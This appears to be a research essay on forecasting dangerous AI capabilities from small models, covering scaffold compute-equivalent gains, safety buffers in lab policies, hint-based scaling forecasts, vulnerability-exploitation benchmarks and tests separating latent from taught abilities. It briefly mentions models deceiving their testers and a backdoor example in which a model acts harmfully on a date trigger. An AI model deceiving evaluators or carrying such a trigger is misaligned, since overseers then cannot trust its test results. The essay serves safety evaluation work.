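The closest published equivalent to an acceleration factor is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement from a technique applied after training.

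### Measuring the gain

The tester takes a model trained with compute C, measures its score with the technique, and estimates C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The gain is C′/C. This definition assumes that both models have the best balance of size and training data for their compute.

This is the acceleration factor A(E), with the pass mark set at the score the model reaches with help. The gain could also be defined as how much less compute a model with help would need to match the score the original model reaches without it. Davidson and colleagues consider that definition equally valid, but the two give different values if the gain changes with scale. The first definition fits a stress test better because the developer starts with a small model that has passed with help.

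Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and no tools. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10^23, just over 20 times as much. Because Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain from tools was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Learning to use the tools took about 0.1 percent of the original training compute.

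On other question-answering benchmarks, Toolformer beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, so its gain was above 7. On translation it didn't improve significantly, even though it had a translation tool, so its gain was about 1. The same model with the same tools therefore had gains from about 1 to more than 20, depending on the task.

Even "above 20" is uncertain, because Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different model families with different training data. GPT-3 was also trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, when about 20 would have made the best use of its compute. A smaller model trained on more data with the same compute would have scored higher and might have beaten Toolformer.

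Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques:

| Technique | Comparison | Gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting (the model reasons step by step before answering) | PaLM with 62 billion parameters against PaLM with 540 billion, school mathematics | about 9, and higher on some tasks | up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, HumanEval | above 10 | about 80 times |
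| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters against GPT-3 with 175 billion, GSM8K | above 26 | 200 times |
| AlphaCode's fine-tuning and selection of programs | 300 million parameters against 1 billion, programming contests | about 6 | under 2 times |

All of these figures are calculated from other researchers' published results, without new experiments. Many are lower bounds, and each holds for one benchmark at one scale. The LATS figure also depends on outside estimates of the training compute for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has not published.

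Most of the gain in the AlphaCode figure came from better fine-tuning, although people often attribute it to choosing among programs. The selection step groups candidate programs by how they behave and submits one from each of the largest groups. With 1,000 candidates per problem, adding this step changed the billion-parameter model's solve rate only slightly, from 12.4 percent to 12.2 percent.

The chain-of-thought gain was smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a 52-billion-parameter model from a family that was probably better trained. On seven of eight datasets, it was between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave no usable estimate because, without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The new tasks were also less mathematical, so better training may explain only part of the difference.

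Estimated gains can also be absurdly large. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, when it also used majority voting. They got this figure by extending a straight line through PaLM's scores on MATH, and they call some of these estimates implausible. If extra training compute barely improves a benchmark score, C′ becomes enormous even when the technique helps only moderately.

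C′ does not exist for many agent tasks, because a model without tools cannot browse the web or run a program, however large it is. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for several scaffolds and suggested comparing scaffolds with each other instead. The missing estimates matter little to a developer worried about misuse, because attackers will have tools too.

### A gain that changes with scale

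A larger problem for forecasting is that scaffolds and prompts often help large models more than small ones. Chain-of-thought prompting usually improved the larger PaLM models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Success rate without scaffold | Success rate with scaffold |
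|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2% | 2% |
| 10^23 | 5% | 12% |
| 10^24 | 12% | 45% |
| 10^25 | 25% | 80% |
| 10^26 | 45% | 95% |

The smallest model is too weak to use the scaffold, so its gain is 1. At 10^23 FLOP the scaffold is worth ten times the compute, and at 10^24 it is worth a hundred times. The 10^24 model succeeds 45 percent of the time with the scaffold, but a developer who measured the gain at 10^23 and assumed it was constant would expect 25 percent. A developer who tested only the smallest model would conclude the scaffold was useless.

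Measurements from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether stronger models gain more or less from scaffolding than weaker ones. *AgentSynth* (2025) tested models that operate a computer through its screen. A scaffold with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of two weaker models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, on the easiest tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 reached the highest scores with the same scaffold, but those scores alone don't show whether they gained more from it.

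In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), the same scaffold helped a small model and hurt a larger one. The task was to write a missing piece of code in a large software project. Two models fine-tuned for agent work had ten steps to find the right file and complete it. The scaffold raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.9 to 24.5 but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 66.6 to 39.6. With 75 steps, the larger model scored 63.5, so the ten-step limit caused most of the drop. A developer who tested it with only ten steps would have badly underestimated it as an agent.

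*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a version with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing, and one that wrote a full plan first. Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models.

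This was roughly true on the easier tasks, where the best and worst scaffolds differed by 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the study, and by 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, its most capable. On the harder tasks, Opus had the largest difference in the study, 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. But the difference was only 6 points for GPT-5.5, another leading model, so capability alone does not explain the pattern.

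The experiment has two weaknesses. All the models ran with reasoning mode off, although people would normally turn it on for hard tasks, and the simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. The experiment also compared scaffolds with one another, so its results cannot be converted into training compute.

A scaffold's quality may depend on which model wrote it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 in accuracy from scaffolds it had built, and the highest scores came with scaffolds built by stronger models. The techniques most closely associated with success encoded the task's structure in the scaffold. Some of the ability then comes from the model that built the scaffold, and a small model that passes a test with such a scaffold has received something close to a hint. Next year's models could also make this year's more capable by building scaffolds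 for them, without anyone retraining them.

Stronger models might eventually work out their own good procedures and need scaffolds less, but that had not fully happened by October 2026. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that scaffolding supplied by developers still gave GPT-5.6-sol an advantage. A small change to an agent's instructions also raised average scores in all four set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and in seven of eight maze comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the effects were small and mixed. The better agents used more tokens, and it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the extra computation alone.

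Given these results, a developer has little reason to assume that a scaffold's gain at one model scale will hold at another. To estimate what attackers could do, it seems safer to test each small model with a scaffold adapted to it and extrapolate directly from those scores.

### Forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) made separate forecasts for agents with simple scaffolds and agents with highly developed ones. They started from models' release dates because companies had mostly stopped publishing how much compute they used. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and then an S-shaped curve from that rating to a benchmark score. On six older benchmarks, the typical error for leading models was about 10 percentage points.

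The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33 percent of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent in the best public one.

They also made forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and where a score of 1 matches human experts:

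| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Target score | Date with low elicitation | Date with high elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1 | December 2026 | no forecast |

On SWE-Bench Verified, better elicitation brought the date for reaching 90 percent forward by 22 months. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, 22 months is equivalent to about 5.4 times as much compute, or more if better algorithms are counted too. The six-month gain on Cybench is equivalent to only about 1.6 times as much, probably because far fewer people had worked on scaffolds for it.

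The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was far too low. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 percent in a scaffold with just two tools, a command line and a file editor, and 82.0 percent when it made several parallel attempts and a scoring model chose among them. The high-elicitation forecast of 87 percent for January 2026 was much closer.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned of this kind of error, because their method left out the new practice of training models to reason at length before answering. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned this way and needed an elaborate scaffold much less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The best scaffold added about 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the extra attempts and selection added about 5 for Sonnet 4.5. Some of what had counted as elicitation was now part of training, so a forecast for "simple" use in early 2025 no longer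 described simple use by the end of the year.

The Cybench forecasts probably erred in the same direction. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. That is not a Cybench score, but it makes mid-2027 look too late a date for reaching 90 percent on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast is hard to prove wrong because its 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

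### How much margin to leave

If scaffolds keep improving after a model's release, a test on release day gives only a lower bound on what the model will be able to do. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of capability that worries them. They also wanted developers to test with the best techniques available, and thought that closely monitoring how people use a model could reduce the buffer it needs.

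The size of the buffer depends on the expected gain. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training compute to do a dangerous task with today's scaffolds, and better scaffolds will add the equivalent of a fivefold increase in training compute while the model is in use. Safeguards would then have to start with models trained on 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer could also lower the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 percent of the time, and the warning level as reached if it passed half the tasks.

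That policy also had a sixfold buffer and set aside 1 percent of compute for elicitation. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The new version required testers to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It required full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, or after six months of improvements made after training.

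A sixfold buffer would have been tight on that schedule. If effective compute grew fourfold between tests, only a factor of 1.5 would remain for anything the tests had missed. Several of the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated are much larger, although a developer who already tests with the best known scaffold needs room only for later improvements. A May 2025 version of the policy allowed Anthropic to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, which left the distance to judgement.

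The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and contains neither a numerical buffer nor a fixed budget for elicitation. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model. Anthropic can account for better scaffolds in its regular reports, but the reports do not estimate in advance how much improvement to expect.

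OpenAI takes a similar view of elicitation. Its current rules are in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. It plans to run cheap tests often and more rigorous ones less often.

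The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, describes wider practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It recommends leaving "buffer room for technique improvement", treating test results as valid for a limited time, or both. It also suggests that developers may be able to estimate the gain from elicitation using earlier tests if a model is only slightly better than its predecessor, but may need new experiments after a large jump in capability. This is sensible given the scaffold results, because an old gain is least reliable when the new model is very different.

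The Frontier Model Forum's advice on when to test depends on the risk. Misuse by people with few resources usually requires a widely available model, so developers can test for it close to release. Models that act autonomously or deceive their testers could cause harm during development, and a capable attacker could steal a model before its release, so these risks call for earlier tests. But the Forum considers it hard to extrapolate a model's final capabilities from early checkpoints, and some benchmarks may reveal little until testers have fine-tuned the model. Even for checkpoints close to the finished model, it advises conservative estimates of how capabilities might still change.

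## Partial solutions as an adjustable amount of help

A developer can easily double the number of fine-tuning examples or attempts, but has no obvious way to give a model half a scaffold. Worked solutions are easier to divide. A tester can show a small model a tenth of a solution, then two tenths, and so on up to the whole, and measure its accuracy each time. Van Adrichem and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, where H = 0 is the ordinary test with no hint.

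### Three kinds of hint

Truncation gives the model the first part of a worked solution, such as the first 30 percent at H = 0.3. Masking gives it the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out, so at H = 0.3, 30 percent of the words remain visible. Both methods leave out the final answer because a model could otherwise copy it, and the hint level in masking would then be little more than the probability of revealing the answer.

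GSM8K comes with worked solutions. The other two benchmarks were AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. For these two, van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write solutions, kept the correct ones, and had a model rewrite them to stop just before the answer. A check found that 4 of the 600 AIME solutions and 2 of the 1,760 HLE solutions still revealed the answer.

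The third kind of hint, logit mixing, changes the small model's output scores and adds nothing to its prompt. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The tester adds H times the logits of a stronger "teacher" model to the small model's own, then samples the next token using the combined scores. At H = 0 the teacher has no effect, and as H grows its scores increasingly determine the output.

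The two models have to divide text into the same tokens. Delphi uses the same tokens as Llama 3, according to *About Delphi*, the description of the largest Delphi model by Marin, which built the series. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could therefore be the teacher. Van Adrichem and colleagues placed the worked solution in Llama's context as if Llama had just written it, then asked it to solve the problem another way.

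Accuracy rose smoothly with each kind of hint. Masking raised it steadily, while truncation made little difference until most of the solution was visible. With logit mixing, even the weakest models eventually reached the teacher's accuracy.

### The exchange rate between help and compute

Van Adrichem and colleagues describe all the results for a model family with one equation:

accuracy = max(floor, low + (high − low) × σ(β1 × C + β2 × H + β3))

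C is now the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by 1 when compute rises tenfold. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. "Low" and "high" rescale it to fit the range of scores. The floor is the score of models that cannot yet do the task. The fit determines "low", "high", the floor and the three β values.

Compute and help affect accuracy only through the sum β1 × C + β2 × H. Raising H by 1 adds β2 to the sum, and so does raising C by β2/β1. One unit of hint is therefore worth β2/β1 units of log compute, which is the exchange rate. As a multiple of compute, the acceleration factor is

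A(H) = 10^((β2/β1) × H)

In an invented example, β1 is 2, β2 is 6 and β3 is −47, with limits of 0 and 100 percent and no floor. The exchange rate is 3, so a third of a unit of hint is worth ten times the compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | H = 0 | H = 1/3 | H = 2/3 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 10^21 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |
| 10^22 | 4.7% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
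| 10^23 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

Equal accuracies lie along parallel diagonals. Matching an accuracy one column to the left always takes ten times the compute, whether the accuracy is 4.7 or 73 percent. This is the engineers' condition that a given stress has the same acceleration factor for weak and strong units. A developer with only enough compute for the top two rows could work out β1 and β2 from the hinted columns, then calculate the bottom left cell.

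The exchange rate is in the exponent, like the activation energy in the Arrhenius equation, so small errors in it matter. If it were 2.5 instead of 3, the acceleration factor at H = 1 would be 316 instead of 1,000. But the developer can estimate it from the small models if those models score above the floor at several hint levels.

If the diagonals were not parallel, the exchange rate would depend on the size of the model. If larger models use hints better than small ones, hinted scores rise quickly with scale, partly because of that improvement. A developer who attributes the whole rise to skill at the task will forecast unaided success too early. If hints help small models more, hinted scores rise too slowly and the forecast is too late, which is worse for a warning.

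The measured lines of equal accuracy were closer to parallel with logit mixing than with the other two hints. With masking, they bent near the floor, where the smaller Delphi models all needed about the same amount of help regardless of size. On average, the joint equation was off from the measured accuracies by 3.1 percentage points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Separate curves for every model and every hint level were off by 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7 points, respectively, but needed between 42 and 102 adjustable constants per family instead of six. Assuming a constant exchange rate therefore loses little accuracy within the measured range.

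An older precedent is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), which trained programs to play Hex on boards of different sizes and found that the performance achievable with a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare their hint level to the board size, because changing the board size shifted the curve of performance against compute without changing its shape.

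### Forecasting the largest Delphi model

The main test used Delphi models at twelve compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, with 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of 256 GSM8K problems 32 times at every hint level and 64 times without hints. Without hints, the models below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, and the largest scored 25.9 percent.

With logit mixing, the joint equation predicted the largest model's score to within 3 percentage points when fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP. If accuracy rises with compute about as steeply as in the invented table, that error corresponds to about 20 percent more or less compute. The target model had 1,000 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, whereas the emergence law's longest successful lead was 4.3 times.

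The comparison forecast, an S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints, was too low by 13 points. Adding every model up to 10^22 FLOP improved it by only one point. Van Adrichem and colleagues give these figures in their abstract, but in the caption of their first figure they describe the forecast without hints as too high. That figure shows a different fit, which uses only the three smallest models, whose compute was at least 5,600 times less than the target's. Their scores are so close to zero that they barely constrain the curve, and small random differences between them can tilt it either way. A developer therefore can't correct a forecast made without hints by adding a safety margin in one direction.

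Across nine different sets of small models, the logit-mixing forecast's largest error was 6.6 points, twice its average error. That error occurred when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03 percent of the target's compute. The forecasts stabilized once the biggest model had about 0.2 percent.

The two simpler hints did worse on their own. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, forecasts were substantially too low with masking and substantially too high with truncation. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two, which worked well because the errors had opposite signs. I see no reason to expect the errors to cancel on a new task.

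Logit mixing has its own weak point. The hinted scores level off at the teacher's accuracy, and the equation applies that limit to unaided models too. The limit probably mattered little for a target of 25.9 percent, but it could distort a forecast for a model about to overtake the teacher.

### Other model families and excluded cases

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested four families of finished chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma-3, measuring scale by the number of parameters. Across these families and Delphi, the median forecast error for the largest model in a family was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without. The average of the masking and truncation forecasts was more accurate than the forecast without hints in 17 of the 19 main comparisons.

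The most extreme comparison used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME. The forecast without hints was almost 100 percent, but the true score was about 12 percent. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Part of the improvement in the median therefore comes from comparing hints with a method that sometimes fails completely.

Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded a pair of model family and benchmark from the main results if every model already scored above zero without hints, or if every model scored zero, in which case they considered the prediction trivial. Their forecasts for Qwen3 on AIME, and for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE, are in an appendix. They did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME.

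Leaving out Qwen3 on AIME makes sense, since even its smallest model scores 13 percent. The HLE pairs matter more for early warning. All the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models score between 2.0 and 3.6 percent on HLE, with no steady increase with size, so the right forecast is that the capability does not appear. This forecast is not easy for a method that uses hints, because hinted scores rise with size whether or not unaided success is near. A developer needs to know how often the method gives a false alarm, and a median over families in which the capability did appear does not measure that.

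These choices depended on knowing how the largest models had scored. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the S-shaped equation after seeing results from whole families, including the models they later held out. The forecasts were therefore reconstructions of known results. Marin, however, registered a forecast of the largest Delphi model's final loss in advance, and it was within 0.2 percent. Nobody has yet tested a hinted forecast of accuracy this way.

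### When the same hint level is not the same help

Logit mixing went wrong on Qwen2.5, where the smaller models beat the larger ones at intermediate hint levels because the teacher influenced them more. A small model is often unsure which token comes next, so its scores are closer together than a larger model's, and the teacher's scores easily outweigh them. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model it was helping preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice had the highest combined score 51 percent of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37 percent with the 7-billion-parameter one.

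An engineer would have the same problem with an oven that heated the weakest parts most. Van Adrichem and colleagues rescaled the teacher's scores to match each small model's, which cut the error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. They chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME, so they offer it as a possible fix.

Models from different families can also differ in how well they use hints. In a separate experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models from several families on each benchmark. The models' true scores, from at least 1,024 attempts per problem, were within two percentage points of one another. With truncation, one hinted attempt per problem ranked the models about as accurately as five or six unaided attempts. With masking on AIME, a hinted attempt ranked them no better than an unaided one, because some families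 gained more from the hint than others, which changed their order. An exchange rate measured on one developer's models may therefore be wrong for another's.

### Extra attempts as a hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues treated extra attempts as a hint by setting H = log₂ k for k attempts, so one attempt is H = 0 and each additional unit of H doubles the number of attempts. They fitted the joint equation to pass@k. They aimed to predict accuracy with a single attempt, whereas *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* predicted pass@k itself.

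The equation described the pass@k results well. The forecasts were generally better than those without hints, but they were worse than the average of masking and truncation.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They invented a deliberately useless hint, in which the tester replaces the model's answer with the correct one with probability H. If the model's unaided accuracy is a, its hinted accuracy is

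H + (1 − H) × a

Accuracy rises smoothly with H. But every model with an unaided accuracy of zero gets the same hinted scores, so the hinted scores can't be used to tell which of these models is closer to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that this is true of any hint whose effect depends only on unaided accuracy. No forecast from such hinted scores can be better than the best forecast from the unaided scores.

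For a single problem, pass@k with independent attempts depends only on the success rate for one attempt. More attempts measure that rate more precisely but give no other information about the model. On a whole benchmark, pass@k also reflects how success rates vary between problems. Providing part of a worked solution, by contrast, can distinguish a model that nearly understands a problem from one that does not, even if neither has any realistic chance of solving it alone.

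### Hints for dangerous tasks

The method needs worked solutions to reveal, and for dangerous tasks these may be as scarce, and as risky to write, as fine-tuning examples. A stronger teacher could replace the solution, but if it can already do the task unaided, the warning comes too late for its developer, though it could still help a developer whose models are further behind. A teacher that needs the solution in its context does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to supply the solution.

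Cybersecurity is the most favourable case because developers have already found and fixed many flaws. *CyberGym* (2025) asks an agent to write an input that crashes a program through a known flaw, and defines four levels of help. At level 0, the agent gets only the program's source code. Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, level 2 a record of the crash, and level 3 the corrected code. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has three levels for attacks on websites and internal networks.

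Such help can raise agents' success rates measurably above zero. *BountyBench* (2025) tested eight agents on finding flaws in real systems. Without any information about the flaw, six had success rates that were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When given the type of weakness and the title of the original bug report, all eight had success rates clearly above zero.

These levels are ordered, but the step from level 1 to level 2 may help more or less than the step from 2 to 3, so the levels can't yet serve as a scale in a joint equation. A developer could estimate a separate shift for each level, but that would require more models.

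The developer would also have to decide which level represents use conditions. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 as the most realistic setting for a software developer with a bug report, and treats levels 2 and 3 as leaking part of the solution. But an attacker looking for unknown flaws is at level 0. An attacker who targets computers without a published fix installed may be close to level 3, because the corrected code is part of that attacker's normal use conditions.

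Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful run and let the model finish, though they did not test agents. This would be attractive because long agent tests are expensive. They estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's test on a simulated computer network costs 3,000 to 5,000 dollars with a frontier model, so 10,000 attempts would be unaffordable.

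Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, tried something close to this on programming tasks. They replayed successful runs by frontier models and found the first step at which the program passed its tests. They then showed ten base models (pretrained models without further training) everything before that step and asked them to supply the step itself. These models score almost zero on the full tasks, partly because they cannot reliably operate the tools. With the replayed start and 16 tries, they ranked in nearly the same order as the finished models built from them (rank correlation 0.95). When the base models were ranked by the older HumanEval test instead, the correlation was −0.39.

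That is good evidence that replaying the start of a successful run can reveal differences between models that fail without help. But Yu and colleagues compared models at one point in each run and did not vary the amount of help, so their results give no trend to extrapolate to zero help. Their method also needed successful runs from stronger models.

Earlier attempts to estimate an agent's unaided success rate from its success with help did badly. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, examined two methods that Phuong and colleagues had proposed. One divides a task into milestones, starts the agent at each one, and multiplies the success rates. This worked when a run counted only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low because agents found other routes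 to it, and on seven of ten tasks the true rate fell outside the 97.5 percent confidence interval.

In the other method, an expert reads the model's suggestions for each step, from most to least probable, and picks the first useful one. If the expert picks suggestion number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Each step therefore halves the estimate even when the first suggestion is good, so an agent that needs no help on a ten-step task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024. The estimates had little relation to the true rates and were always too low, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. The method was weak because it fixed its conversion rule in advance, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues estimate their exchange rate from data.

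Results from prepared starting points can be hard to interpret even when every attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and an agent that fails all ten attempts at each. A tester wants to be 97.5 percent confident that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that conclusion for a campaign of up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

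Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed from a position it reached itself than from the one the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this assumption. An agent that broke into a network itself may have learned things about the network that an agent given a replayed start would not know.

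## Whether the provoked capability is the one that scale would produce

Escobar and Meeker begin their guidelines for accelerated tests with the rule that the test must produce the same failure mode that occurs in the field. For a developer, the equivalent rule is that a small model with help must succeed by the same means a larger model would use without help.

The light-emitting diodes described earlier show what happens when a test breaks the rule. Engineers tested them at six temperatures and two currents to predict their life at 20 °C and 20 milliamps. With the data from the harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, included, their estimates of life in normal use were physically impossible. A new failure mode had appeared at that combination, so they dropped those data. An insulating material for electromagnets, tested at five voltage stresses from 100 to 361 kilovolts per millimetre,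 also behaved differently at the harshest setting. Its life fell along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes at the lower four stresses but departed from that line at the highest, probably because heat built up in a way that did not matter at lower stress.

An accelerated test that produces the wrong failure mode can waste money even when nobody is using it to make a forecast. Wayne Nelson, who wrote a standard textbook on accelerated testing, describes a costly effort to remove a failure that high stress had caused and that would never have occurred in actual use.

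These engineers could compare several stress levels and examine the parts that failed. A developer whose small model passes a test after fine-tuning sees only correct answers, which look the same whatever mechanism produced them.

### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Fine-tuning may have revealed an ability the small model already had, or it may have taught the model a new one. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate these cases by what a model can produce within a limited budget of sampling and search. They call training "elicitation" when it makes behaviour already achievable within that budget more frequent, and "creation" when it makes new behaviour achievable. The budget matters because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts every ability would count as latent.

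If the ability is latent in the small model, more pretraining may well strengthen it until a plain prompt is enough to elicit it. If the ability came from the fine-tuning examples, a larger model will have it without fine-tuning only if it can learn the same thing from its pretraining data. A taught ability could still be an early sign of what larger models will learn, since a model that needs little teaching may be close to learning the skill anyway, but the developer would need evidence of that.

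Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to separate the two cases by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. For each example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences is the excess description length.

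Suppose a model starts by guessing on questions with four options, which is a loss of 2 bits per question. If fine-tuning reveals an ability, the loss might drop to 0.4 bits after four examples and stay there. If fine-tuning teaches the ability, the loss might fall steadily to 0.4 bits over 1,000 examples. After 1,000 examples the two models score the same, but the first has taken in about 6 bits and the second about 800. The average per example also moves in opposite directions:

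| Training examples | Bits per example if revealed | Bits per example if taught |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.8 |

*Bits That Count*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found such patterns across several model families and kinds of task. Reaching a similar score took orders of magnitude less information when the ability was already present, and sometimes a single example was enough. One example can be enough because it only has to show which existing skill the task calls for. For instance, a model asked what 2 + 2 is could reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and an example shows which answer the tester wants.

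Calling an ability latent because it took few bits to bring out risks being circular. The best evidence against this is an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication in a particular notation. A task that had previously looked like teaching a new ability then looked like revealing an existing one, and needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. When they shuffled the answers at random, the result fell to nearly zero, so it is not just a measure of training effort. But they warn that it can't show how a model arrives at its answers, and that learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve.

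### Three controls for a fine-tuning test

The simplest control is to fine-tune on very little data. A handful of examples can prompt a model to use a skill it already has but can rarely teach it a complicated new one. Limiting how much of the model can change serves a similar purpose. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the improvement from full fine-tuning.

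That limit is much stricter than the one in the emergence-law experiments, where the smallest possible LoRA correction moved the point of emergence about as far as full fine-tuning did. Even a minimal correction to a model of that size has at least roughly 100,000 parameters. The answers to 10,000 four-option questions contain at most 20,000 bits, so the correction could have stored them, and the LoRA result is compatible with both readings.

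Another control is to train on one type of task and test on a different type. Otherwise, passing the test may show only that the model can learn what it was taught. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of responding to a secret trigger. A developer could probably train even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. But if the training tasks differ too much from the test tasks, training may not remove whatever held the model back on the test. Success on a new type of task is therefore good evidence of a latent ability, but failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that training didn't bring it out.

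The developer can also give the same training to a weaker base model. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. If only the stronger model improves, its existing abilities must have contributed, although the relevant ability might be that it learns better from examples. To forecast from these results, the developer needs to know whether this contribution grows steadily with scale, which running the comparison at several model sizes would show.

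On knowledge-heavy tasks, fine-tuning can raise the score by supplying the facts, as when a model is trained on a virology textbook and then tested on its contents. A larger model would know those facts without fine-tuning only if they appeared often enough in its pretraining data, which a developer may have filtered. The test questions should therefore depend on facts that the fine-tuning examples do not contain. If the score still rises, the facts must have come from pretraining.

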